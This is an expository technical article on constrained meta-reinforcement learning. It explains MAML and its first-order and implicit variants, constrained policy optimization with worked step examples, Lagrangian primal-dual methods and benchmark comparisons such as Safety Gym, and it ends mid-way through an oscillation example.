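# Constrained gradient-based meta-learning: keeping expected cost under a limit while a policy adapts

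## Adapting to a new task while limiting cost

Constrained meta-reinforcement learning methods train an agent on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one within a few trials while the harm it does, measured as a cost, stays under a set limit. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. "Meta" refers to a second layer of learning, in which training across tasks gives the agent a better starting point for each new task. The field combines two methods that appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2017, one for adapting quickly and the other for limiting cost.

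In *Constrained Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Safety Guarantee with Differentiable Convex Programming*, Cho and Sun (2023) rewarded a simulated car for driving in a circle and counted a cost against it for leaving a marked region or entering a hazard zone. During training, the circle had a radius between 0.7 and 1.0, the course held three to seven hazards, and the cost limit was 10. In the test, the radius was between 1.2 and 1.5, there were seven to twelve hazards, and the limit was 5. The car had to learn each unfamiliar test course by driving it, and driving badly while learning added to the cost.

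### Policies, returns and the cost limit

Each course is a task, and the standard way to model a task is as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $R$ for each such move. For the car, a state is a list of 56 numbers and an action is a pair. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. In practice it is a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$, written $\pi_\theta$.

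Running a policy produces a trajectory $\tau=(s_0,a_0,s_1,a_1,\dots)$, the record of one attempt, or episode. The expected return of the policy is the average, over all the trajectories it might produce, of the total discounted reward:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma \in [0,1)$ gives later rewards less weight. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ afterwards, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from following $\pi$ throughout, starting in $s$. The advantage $A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$ is positive when the action is better than what the policy does on average in that state.

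Advantages matter because they link any two policies. For a new policy $\pi'$ and an old policy $\pi$,

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A^{\pi}(s,a)\big],$$

where $\rho^{\pi'}$ is the discounted distribution of the states that the new policy visits. The trouble is that nobody has samples from $\rho^{\pi'}$ before running $\pi'$. Practical methods substitute the states that the old policy visited, which is a good approximation only while the two policies are close.

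The policy gradient is the direction in parameter space in which expected return rises fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,A^{\pi_\theta}(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

A step along the policy gradient makes actions with positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The gradient is an average that an algorithm estimates from a batch of episodes, so the estimate is noisy. The episodes must come from the current policy.

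How close two policies are is usually a matter of KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). In a given state,

$$D_{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi)[s]=\sum_a \pi'(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi'(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

The KL divergence between two policies in a given state is zero when they choose actions with the same probabilities and positive otherwise. If the old policy goes left or right with equal probability, a new policy that goes left 60% of the time has a divergence of about 0.02 from it, and one that goes left 90% of the time has a divergence of about 0.37. Averaging over the visited states gives a single divergence for the whole policy. The policies whose average divergence stays below a small threshold form a trust region, where local estimates of reward and cost are still reliable enough to use.

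To limit harm, one adds a cost $C$ to the task, with its own expected total $J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[\sum_t\gamma^t C(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})]$, and a cost limit $d$. The result is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), and the problem becomes

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d.$$

A policy that satisfies the inequality is feasible. Linear programming solves a CMDP exactly when there are few states and actions and the transition probabilities are known. For neural-network policies, *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) proposed updates that stay within a KL trust region and raise reward while keeping estimated cost within the limit. The method treats reward and cost separately because designers often find it easier to specify how much harm is tolerable than to build the right amount of caution into a reward.

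The discount factor also applies to cost. With $\gamma=0.99$, a collision at step 200 counts about 13% as much as the same collision at the start, so a policy can stay under the limit on expected discounted cost and still do a fair amount of damage late in an episode.

### Model-agnostic meta-learning

Training a policy from scratch on each new course would take far more than a few driving trials. In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) proposed training the starting parameters so that one or a few ordinary gradient steps are enough to adapt the policy to a new course. The method, MAML, works with any model that learns by gradient descent.

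It has two nested loops. The inner loop adapts the starting policy to one task. With $J_i$ for the expected return in task $i$ and $\alpha$ for the step size, a single inner step is

$$\theta_i'=\theta+\alpha\nabla_\theta J_i(\theta).$$

The starting policy $\pi_\theta$ is the meta-policy, and $\pi_{\theta_i'}$ is the adapted policy. The outer loop changes $\theta$ so that the adapted policies do well across tasks:

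$$\max_\theta\;\sum_i J_i(\theta_i')=\max_\theta\;\sum_i J_i\big(\theta+\alpha\nabla_\theta J_i(\theta)\big).$$

(Finn and colleagues write this objective equivalently as minimizing a loss, the negative of the return.) In reinforcement learning, one round of training runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of tasks.
2. In each task, run the meta-policy for several episodes and estimate the policy gradient.
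3. Take the inner step to get the adapted policy for that task.
4. Run the adapted policy for a fresh set of episodes in the same task.
5. Use the fresh episodes from all the tasks to update $\theta$.

With more than one inner step, the algorithm repeats the second and third items, using new episodes each time because the policy has changed. Only the inner loop runs at test time.

The outer update needs the meta-gradient, the derivative of the adapted policy's return with respect to the starting parameters. By the chain rule,

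$$\nabla_\theta J_i(\theta_i')=\big(I+\alpha\nabla^2_\theta J_i(\theta)\big)\,\nabla J_i(\theta_i').$$

The last factor is the ordinary policy gradient at the adapted policy. The bracketed factor is the derivative of the adapted parameters with respect to the starting parameters. It contains the Hessian $\nabla^2_\theta J_i(\theta)$, the matrix of second derivatives, because the inner step already contains a first derivative. With several inner steps, the gradient contains one such bracketed factor per step, all multiplied together.

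A toy case shows what the bracket does. Suppose a policy has a single parameter $\theta$, and the return is $-\tfrac12\theta^2$ in task A and $-2(\theta-1)^2$ in task B. The optimum is at 0 for A and 1 for B, and B's return is four times as sharply curved. With $\alpha=0.2$, one inner step covers 20% of the distance to the optimum in A and 80% in B. Without adaptation, the best compromise would be 0.8. MAML's objective puts the start at 0.2 instead, closer to A's optimum, because the inner step covers most of the distance in B.

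Finn and colleagues tested MAML in reinforcement learning with a point that had to move to a goal in the plane and two simulated bodies, a two-dimensional "cheetah" and a four-legged "ant", that had to run at a given speed or in a given direction. Each gradient step used 20 episodes of 200 timesteps in most of the running tasks and 40 episodes in the ant's direction task. The MAML policies performed well after two or three gradient steps. Policies pretrained in the ordinary way on the same tasks adapted much more slowly and sometimes did worse than randomly initialized ones.

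### Cheaper meta-gradients

Computing second derivatives takes time and memory, so first-order MAML leaves them out. It replaces the bracket with the identity matrix, and the outer loop then uses $\nabla J_i(\theta_i')$, the gradient at the adapted policy. On the image-recognition benchmark MiniImagenet, with five classes and one example of each, Finn and colleagues measured 48.07% accuracy for this version and 48.70% for full MAML. The network computation ran about a third faster with the first-order version.

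*On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) explains why first-order MAML loses so little compared with full MAML. For small steps, the expected gradient of each method is a sum of two parts. One leads to the best single policy for all tasks without adaptation. The other makes learning fast by increasing the agreement between gradients from different batches of the same task, so that a step on one batch also helps on the next. After one inner step, full MAML gives this second part a weight of $2\alpha$, and first-order MAML gives it half that, $\alpha$. The same paper introduced Reptile, which trains on a task for $k$ steps and then moves the initial parameters part of the way towards the result, without a separate outer gradient.

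In the toy case above, first-order MAML settles at 0.5 instead of 0.2, and after adaptation the combined shortfall in return is 0.100 instead of 0.064. More data would not help, because *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) describes the bias of first-order MAML as irreducible. First-order MAML also compares less well with full MAML on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, than on MiniImagenet. With 20 Omniglot classes and one example of each, full MAML reached 95.8% and first-order MAML 89.4%.

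Those Omniglot figures appear in the paper that introduced a different shortcut, by Rajeswaran, Finn and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients*. They let the inner loop run to the solution of a problem with a penalty for straying from the start. In terms of returns, the adapted parameters $\phi_i$ maximize $J_i(\phi)-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\phi-\theta\|^2$. At the solution, $\nabla J_i(\phi_i)=\lambda(\phi_i-\theta)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $\theta$ and rearranging gives

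$$\frac{d\phi_i}{d\theta}=\Big(I-\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\nabla^2 J_i(\phi_i)\Big)^{-1}.$$

The formula depends only on the parameters at the end of the inner loop, so the method does not need to store the steps that led to them. In Rajeswaran and colleagues' Omniglot test, ordinary MAML used more memory with every inner step and filled a 12-gigabyte graphics card at about 16 steps, while the implicit method's memory use stayed constant. The implicit method uses an iterative solver because inverting the matrix directly would be infeasible for a large network. The better of its two variants scored 96.18% on the 20-class test. These experiments covered only image recognition, and the researchers left reinforcement learning to future work.

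Reinforcement learning brings a difficulty that image recognition lacks, because the starting policy also collects the data from which the inner loop learns. Write $\tau_0$ for an episode from the meta-policy, $\tau_1$ for one from the adapted policy, $p$ for the probability of an episode and $G$ for its return. The full meta-gradient is then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[G(\tau_1)\Big(\frac{d\theta'}{d\theta}\nabla_{\theta'}\log p(\tau_1;\theta')+\nabla_\theta\log p(\tau_0;\theta)\Big)\Big].$$

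The second term credits the meta-policy for gathering episodes that led to a good update. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) reports that implementations often drop it. Dropping it biases the estimate, but the unbiased estimate has such high variance that the biased one often works better.

Researchers also disagree about the Hessian. Foerster and colleagues showed in 2018 that differentiating the usual training loss twice does not give an unbiased estimate of it, and a line of better estimators followed. *Unifying Gradient Estimators for Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) argues that, contrary to a common assumption, an unbiased Hessian times an unbiased policy gradient does not make an unbiased meta-gradient, because the policy gradient is taken at adapted parameters that are themselves a noisy estimate. *A Theoretical Understanding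 of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that methods which learn something other than the starting parameters, such as the discount factor, can avoid the Hessian bias with one inner step but encounter it at the second. *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* (2022) argues instead that, in practice, plugging in an estimate of the true Hessian always adds bias, while the naive method adds none. Much of this disagreement seems to depend on which inner loop one wants to differentiate. An algorithm takes a step computed from sampled episodes, whereas the theory often concerns an idealized step along the exact gradient, and the two steps have different derivatives.

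In a constrained method, the limit on the adapted policy's cost involves $J_{C,i}(\theta_i')$, which has the same nested form as the return. An error in the meta-gradient of this cost can move the initial policy towards ones that exceed the limit after adaptation.

### What MAML leaves out

MAML's objective doesn't include cost, so neither the objective nor its gradient penalizes a policy for exceeding the cost limit. If every policy in the toy case with $\theta$ between 0.1 and 0.3 exceeds the limit, MAML still chooses 0.2 as the starting point, and the inner step for task A then moves $\theta$ to 0.16. Both policies exceed the limit.

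MAML's objective makes matters worse. Beck and colleagues explain that it usually scores only the last policy the inner loop produces. The earlier episodes are a free exploration period, in which even reward counts only through its effect on the update, and this encourages risk-taking. If driving straight through the hazards is the quickest way to locate the circle, an unconstrained outer loop will favour a meta-policy that does so.

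Gradient-based adaptation is also slow to react. Beck and colleagues give the example of a kitchen robot that must learn which surfaces are hot. A policy-gradient method may touch the stove several times before its first update, because it needs several episodes to estimate a gradient. At 20 episodes per step, a bad meta-policy repeats its mistake through all 20. The update can then make the policy worse, since the gradient is only an estimate. Methods that adapt through the memory of a recurrent network can change their behavior after one touch, but they tend to generalize poorly to tasks unlike those in training. A gradient-based inner loop can still learn such tasks given enough data, which is the main argument for keeping gradients and trying to make them safe.

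Experimental results agree with the theory. One of Cho and Sun's baselines was trust region policy optimization, which maximizes reward within a KL trust region and ignores cost. It reached high returns but exceeded the cost limit by a wide margin. In *Constrained Meta Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Daaboul, Kuhm and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that MAML, its first-order version, Reptile and the implicit method all tend to learn initializations without accounting for safety.

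Subtracting cost from reward with a fixed weight makes the objective depend on cost without changing MAML, but the weight does not determine how much cost results. The same weight may bring expected cost down to 4 on a course where the hazards are easy to avoid and leave it at 16 on one where the fastest route crosses three hazards. A Lagrange multiplier addresses this by adjusting the weight, raising it while the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it while cost is below the limit. Cho and Sun instead build the limit into the update itself. They argue that the first-order and implicit shortcuts do not accommodate a hard constraint, although Daaboul and colleagues later built a constrained version of MAML on first-order meta-gradients.

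### Three questions about a safety guarantee

Papers on constrained meta-learning commonly claim that their method satisfies the constraints. This claim can mean several quite different things, which readers can distinguish by asking three questions.

A safety guarantee may cover only some of the policies involved in adaptation. With five inner steps there are six: the meta-policy, four intermediate policies and the final adapted policy. The first five must all run in the new task because each update needs fresh episodes. A guarantee for the adapted policy alone therefore covers none of the adaptation episodes, and one for the meta-policy alone covers only the first batch. In *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) say an algorithm explores safely if every policy it runs in the test task is feasible. This property, also called anytime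 safety, is clearly what one wants for a real car. Their definition does not cover training across tasks, which they assume takes place in a simulator where violations hurt nobody. Daaboul and colleagues aim for safety during that training as well.

*Which tasks does it cover?* Ni and Kamgarpour distinguish methods that satisfy the constraints in expectation over tasks from methods that satisfy them uniformly, in every task. The gap between the two is easy to underrate. Take two tasks with a cost limit of 10, and let the adapted policies have expected costs of 4 and 16. The average is

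$$\frac{4+16}{2}=10,$$

so the method meets the limit on average, while in one of the two tasks its policy exceeds the limit by 60%. Whoever owns the second robot gets no benefit from the slack in the first.

Even with more tasks, the average cost can meet the limit while most tasks exceed it. If 99 out of 100 tasks have an expected cost of 10.1 and the last has 0.1, the average is exactly 10, but 99% of the tasks exceed a limit of 10. Limiting the average does rule out large violations in many tasks at once, but it gives very little protection for any particular task. When costs cannot be negative and their average is at most 10, no more than half of the tasks can reach 20 and no more than a tenth can reach 100.

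A worst-case guarantee requires $J_{C,i}\le d$ in every task, including rare and difficult ones. It may reduce reward considerably, because the initial policy must then suit the most restrictive task. An intermediate guarantee requires only that a randomly drawn task have a feasible adapted policy with at least a stated probability, such as 95%. All these guarantees apply to tasks drawn from the training distribution. They would not cover Cho and Sun's tests, which ran their car on wider circles with more hazards than any training course had.

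An algorithm can only estimate a policy's true expected cost, $J_C(\pi)$, from a batch of episodes. If 20 episodes have an average cost of 9 with a standard deviation of 8, the standard error is about 1.8, so a true expected cost of 11 or 12 would not be very surprising. A policy whose measured cost is under the limit may therefore well have a true expected cost above it.

Theorems often assume exact gradients and advantages, so their guarantees apply to the program only to the extent that its estimates are accurate. Stronger results allow for sampling error and hold with a stated confidence. That confidence accounts for the chance of unrepresentative sampled episodes, whereas the 95% in the example above referred to the draw of the task. "With high probability" can mean either. One practical protection is a safety margin, the amount by which a policy's expected cost lies below the limit.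 With a margin of 4, an error of 2 does not push the expected cost over the limit.

Even a policy that satisfies the constraint can exceed the limit in single episodes, because a CMDP restricts only the average cost over episodes. For example, a policy that incurs no cost in nine episodes out of ten and a cost of 100 in the tenth has an expected cost of 10, so it satisfies a limit of 10. That may be acceptable if the cost measures wear on a motor, but not if it measures collisions with people.

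In *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) make this their main objection to existing safe meta-learning methods. They require safety at every state the agent visits, with high probability, and replace expected cost with the probability of never entering an unsafe state. That probability depends on what the agent has learned about its task so far, since the same position on the track can be safe for a car that has located the hazards and unsafe for one that has just arrived. They therefore compute the probability from the physical state and the agent's current belief about the task.

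## Keeping a single policy update within a cost limit, 2017 to 2021

The cost of adapting to a task depends on each policy update in the inner loop. Researchers worked on keeping a single update within a cost limit before anyone did so inside a meta-learner. Given a policy and a batch of its episodes, an algorithm must pick the next policy so that reward rises while expected cost stays at or below $d$. This is difficult because the episodes come from the old policy, while the limit applies to the new one.

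Constrained policy optimization (CPO) predicts the new policy's cost and allows an update only if the prediction is within the limit. Lagrangian methods subtract a weighted cost from the reward and adjust the weight during training. Constraint-rectified policy optimization (CRPO) raises reward until the policy exceeds the limit, then uses the next update to reduce cost. Meta-learning methods later adopted each of the three as an inner loop.

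### Predicting a new policy's cost from old episodes

The identity that links the returns of two policies holds for cost as well. With $A_C^{\pi}$ for the cost advantage, the extra expected cost of an action over what the policy incurs on average in that state,

$$J_C(\pi')=J_C(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

CPO substitutes the old policy's states for the new policy's, which gives the surrogate

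$$\hat J_C(\pi')=J_C(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

An algorithm can estimate the surrogate from old episodes by weighting each recorded action by $\pi'(a\mid s)/\pi(a\mid s)$. The surrogate for reward has the same form, with $J$ and $A^\pi$ in place of $J_C$ and $A_C^\pi$.

The substitution can make the surrogate underestimate the new policy's cost. For example, a car passes one fork in each episode. Its old policy takes a shortcut 10% of the time and, once on it, cuts through a hazard 10% of the time, at a cost of 100. Ignoring discounting, the expected cost is $0.1\times0.1\times100=1$. The new policy raises both rates to 20%, so its expected cost is 4. The surrogate gives 3 because it adds 1 for the extra trips down the shortcut, at the old rate of hazard crossings, and 1 for the extra crossings, at the old rate of trips.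 It leaves out the extra crossings on the extra trips. With a cost limit of 3, the new policy would appear feasible but exceed the limit.

If both probabilities rise only to 15%, the true cost is 2.25 and the surrogate gives 2. Halving the change in the probabilities cuts the error to a quarter, so the surrogate is much more accurate for small steps.

Achiam and colleagues proved a general limit on this error. They first bounded how far the visited states can shift when the policy changes:

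$$\|\rho^{\pi'}-\rho^{\pi}\|_1\le\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho^\pi}\big[D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]\big].$$

$D_{TV}$, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities. A shift in the visited states can change the cost by at most the size of the shift times the largest expected cost advantage in any state, $\varepsilon=\max_s|\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}[A_C^\pi(s,a)]|$, times the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ from the identity. Pinsker's inequality, $D_{TV}\le\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$, then turns total variation into KL divergence. With $\bar D_{KL}$ for the divergence averaged over the old policy's states, the result is

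$$J_C(\pi')\le\hat J_C(\pi')+\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\bar D_{KL}(\pi'\|\pi)}.$$

An algorithm could require the whole right-hand side to be at most $d$. Given exact quantities and a feasible first policy, every update would then be feasible, and a solution would always exist because keeping the current policy satisfies the constraint. Achiam and colleagues formulated this update but decided against it because, for discount factors near 1, the penalty on divergence is so large that the policy would hardly change.

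CPO drops the penalty and uses a trust region of size $\delta$ instead:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat J_C(\pi)\le d,\quad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k)\le\delta.$$

Without the cost constraint, constrained policy optimization (CPO) is the same as trust region policy optimization (TRPO). In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) used TRPO to train simulated robots to swim, hop and walk. CPO gives up strict feasibility to take larger steps, so even the exact solution of the CPO problem can exceed the cost limit.

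### Computing the step

For a neural network the problem is still too hard to solve directly. CPO replaces both surrogates with straight-line approximations around the current parameters $\theta_k$ and the KL divergence with a quadratic one. (The divergence has no linear part, because both it and its gradient are zero at $\theta_k$.) Writing $x=\theta-\theta_k$ for the step,

$$\max_x\; g^\top x\quad\text{subject to}\quad c+b^\top x\le0,\quad \tfrac12x^\top Hx\le\delta.$$

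Here $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of reward and cost, $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the divergence, and $c=J_C(\pi_k)-d$ is the current policy's excess over the limit, negative when the policy has a safety margin. This is a convex problem, and when it has a solution the step has the form

$$x^*=\frac1\mu H^{-1}(g-\nu b).$$

The number $\mu$ sets the length of the step, and $\nu$ is the weight on cost. With a single constraint, both have a formula, and CPO computes them from scratch at every update. It finds $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$ with the conjugate gradient method, an iterative solver, because inverting $H$ would take too much computation with thousands of parameters.

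Suppose a policy has two parameters, $H$ is the identity matrix and $\delta=0.02$, so a step can be at most 0.2 long. Let $g=(1,1)$ and $b=(1,0)$, so increasing either parameter raises reward, but only increasing the first raises cost. The step then depends on the current excess as follows.

| Excess $c$ | Step | Change in cost | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | (0.141, 0.141) | +0.141 | +0.283 |
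| −0.1 | (0.100, 0.173) | +0.100 | +0.273 |
| 0 | (0, 0.200) | 0 | +0.200 |
| +0.1 | (−0.100, 0.173) | −0.100 | +0.073 |
| +0.3 | (−0.200, 0) | −0.200 | −0.200 |

When expected cost is well below the limit, the constraint has no effect and CPO takes the same step as TRPO. When cost is at the limit, CPO moves along the constraint boundary. When the policy is slightly over the limit, CPO can reduce cost and still gain some reward.

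The bottom row is different, because no step of length 0.2 removes an excess of 0.3. In general, the most that the linearized cost can fall within the trust region is $\sqrt{2\delta\,b^\top H^{-1}b}$. If the excess is larger than that, the problem has no solution, and CPO takes a recovery step that ignores reward and reduces cost as fast as the trust region allows:

$$x=-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^\top H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b.$$

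Recovery can take several updates. A policy with an expected cost of 16 and a limit of 10 needs three updates if each can lower the cost by only 2. Those three would use more than half of a five-step inner loop.

A backtracking line search follows either kind of step. Because the linear and quadratic approximations may be inaccurate, the algorithm uses the old episodes to recompute the surrogate cost and the KL divergence at the proposed policy, and shortens the step until both estimates satisfy their constraints. Since it uses only the old episodes, the line search catches errors from the approximations but not the error in the surrogate. In the fork example, it would compute a cost of 3 for the new policy and accept it.

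### The worst-case bound

Because the exact solution satisfies $\hat J_C\le d$ and $\bar D_{KL}\le\delta$, the general error bound gives a limit on its true cost:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

As before, $d$ is the cost limit, $\delta$ the size of the trust region, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $\varepsilon$ the largest expected cost advantage in any state.

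Take $\delta=0.01$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. The permitted excess is

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02}\times0.99\times0.1}{0.01^2}\approx140.$$

If each step costs at most 1, however, no policy can have a total discounted cost above $1/(1-0.99)=100$, so the bound is true but rules out no policy. The assumption $\varepsilon=0.1$ is not harsh, since a single action's cost advantage could in principle be as large as 100 here. Achiam and colleagues ran their experiments with $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.995$, which makes the factor in front of $\varepsilon$ about 5,600. Guaranteeing an excess below 1 would then require $\varepsilon$ to be less than 0.0002.

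The formula still shows how the error scales. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the excess shrinks with the square root of $\delta$, so it approaches zero as the trust region shrinks. Reducing it to 1 in the example requires a $\delta$ of about 0.0000005, some 20,000 times smaller. The true scaling is more favorable if the policies stay close in every state and not merely on average, because $\varepsilon$ then shrinks along with the step and the excess falls in proportion to $\delta$. This agrees with the fork example, where halving the change left a quarter of the error.

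Long horizons make the bound too loose to be useful. To hold the permitted excess fixed, $\delta$ must shrink roughly with the fourth power of $1-\gamma$. On a short task with $\gamma=0.9$, the same $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ give an excess of 1.3 out of a possible 10, which is a usable guarantee.

The excess also does not build up across updates. Each CPO problem starts from the current policy's cost, $J_C(\pi_k)$, so an overshoot at one update enters the next as a positive $c$, and the next solution must again satisfy $\hat J_C\le d$. This makes the bound much more useful for an inner loop than one that grew with the number of updates.

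The bound assumes exact advantages, exact costs and an exact solution. It does not cover recovery steps, which are taken when the problem has no solution. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which extends the analysis to another type of constraint, notes that its bounds, like CPO's, leave out the error from estimating advantages and costs from episodes. *ProSh* (2025) states that trust-region methods in general do not formally guarantee a safe update, even late in training, which is correct for the implementations people actually run.

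### CPO in experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on simulated robots, including a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. In the Circle task, a robot earned reward for running around a wide circle and incurred a cost of 1 for each timestep outside a narrower safe strip. In the Gather task, it collected apples and had to avoid bombs. The cost limits ranged from 0.1 for the point mass in Gather to 10 for the ant and the humanoid in Circle.

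As a precaution, the algorithm constrained a larger cost than the real one in every environment except Point-Gather. This larger cost was the real cost plus the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 timesteps. A small neural network learned to make that prediction during training.

CPO kept the constrained quantity close to its limit in all the environments, and almost exactly at it in the simpler Point-Circle and Point-Gather. Most of the published curves show the enlarged cost, but a separate comparison of the true cost found that CPO nearly met the limit even without the enlargement, and did better with it. The Lagrangian baseline used the same trust-region steps and usually ended within the limit, but its cost spiked during training. In Ant-Circle, the spike came at around iteration 350, when the ant learned to run. Fixed penalties did badly. In the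 same task, a weight of 1 led to very high costs, while a weight of 5 produced ants that never learned to earn any reward.

Two years later, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, reported less favorable results for CPO. It introduced Safety Gym, 18 constrained environments in which a point, a car or a four-legged robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. The layout changes at random in every episode. The limit was 25 unsafe timesteps in an episode of 1,000. They compared CPO with two unconstrained methods, TRPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO), and with Lagrangian versions of those two. The table gives the results at the end of training, averaged over the 18 environments and scaled so that PPO scores 1.

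| Algorithm | Return | Excess over the limit | Cost rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

CPO removed only about 40% of PPO's excess cost, whereas the Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of it. With the Doggo robot, CPO's excess was 1.065, slightly higher than for an algorithm that ignores cost. Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's poor results to approximation errors and acknowledged that these results contradicted the one from 2017. They also thought their environments were harder than the earlier ones.

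The two experiments also differ in other ways that probably matter. Ray and colleagues left out the enlarged cost, which had made the 2017 updates more conservative. They also used smaller batches, with 30 episodes for the point and the car and 60 for the doggo, compared with about 200 per update for the 2017 ant in Circle. The Lagrangian methods also gave up return to stay within the cost limit, and PPO-Lagrangian's average return with the doggo was 0.0.

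For meta-learning, the number of updates matters as much as the scores. Ten million timesteps in batches of 30,000 make about 333 updates, and the Doggo robot had more than 1,600. The Lagrangian methods therefore had hundreds of updates to find the right Lagrange multiplier, while MAML's inner loop has a handful.

Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, report that in practice CPO tends to oscillate around the cost limit with high overshoot. They attribute this to noisy cost advantages and to the constraint affecting the step only near the boundary, as in the top row of the table of steps. Their method, C-TRPO, tries to fix this by adding a term to the KL divergence that goes to infinity as a policy's expected cost approaches $d$. Every trust region then contains only feasible policies, whatever its size, so an exact version that started from a feasible policy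 would never exceed the limit. But the new divergence depends on the cost of the policy that the algorithm is still choosing, so C-TRPO also has to use a surrogate, and it keeps a recovery step for when the surrogate fails.

### Putting a price on cost

A Lagrangian method, which many papers call a primal-dual method, moves the constraint into the objective. With a price $\lambda\ge0$ on every unit of cost above the limit, the problem becomes

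$$\max_\pi\,\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\Big[J(\pi)-\lambda\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)\Big].$$

If a policy exceeds the limit, raising $\lambda$ lowers the expression without bound, so the minimum over $\lambda$ is minus infinity. If the policy is feasible, the minimum is $J(\pi)$, attained at $\lambda=0$. Maximizing this minimum over policies therefore gives the best feasible policy. A solution is a saddle point, a pair $(\pi,\lambda)$ where changing $\pi$ alone cannot raise the expression and changing $\lambda$ alone cannot lower it.

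Algorithms look for it by updating both. The policy takes a step that increases $J-\lambda J_C$, and the Lagrange multiplier follows the excess:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) justifies the approach by proving that, under certain assumptions, exchanging the maximum and the minimum leaves the optimal value unchanged. Its convergence theorem leads to a neighbourhood of the optimum, whose size depends on how rich the class of policies is and how well the algorithm solves the problem for each price.

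The multiplier $\lambda$ adjusts slowly. Achiam and colleagues used $\eta=0.01$ in their baseline and started from $\lambda=0$. With an expected cost of 16 and a limit of 10, $\lambda$ then rises by 0.06 per update and reaches 0.3 after five. If the task needs $\lambda=2$, getting there takes 34 updates at the same excess. A larger $\eta$ speeds up the adjustment but overcorrects. Achiam and colleagues also tried starting from $\lambda=1{,}000$ in the Point environments, which kept the policies feasible but could greatly reduce their reward.

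Even with a well-chosen step size, the policies can circle the solution without converging to it. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows a standard primal-dual method oscillating on a choice between two actions. In a simple version of this problem, action A has reward 1 and cost 1, action B has reward 0 and cost 0, and the limit is 0.5. If $p$ is the probability of A, the best feasible policy is $p=0.5$. The objective is $p-\lambda(p-0.5)$, so each policy step changes $p$ in proportion to $1-\lambda$, with $p$ kept between 0 and 1.

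The policy starts at the optimum, $p=0.5$, with $\lambda=0$ and a step size of 0.2 for both $p$ and $\lambda$. Because cost is not yet penalized, $p$ moves away from the optimum, to 0.7, then 0.9, then 1. It stays at 1 until $\lambda$ passes 1, at update 12. $\lambda$ keeps rising while $p$ is above 0.5, and the policy is not feasible again until update 20. By then $\lambda$ is almost 1.6, which pushes $p$ down to 0 before it rises and exceeds the limit again at update 37.

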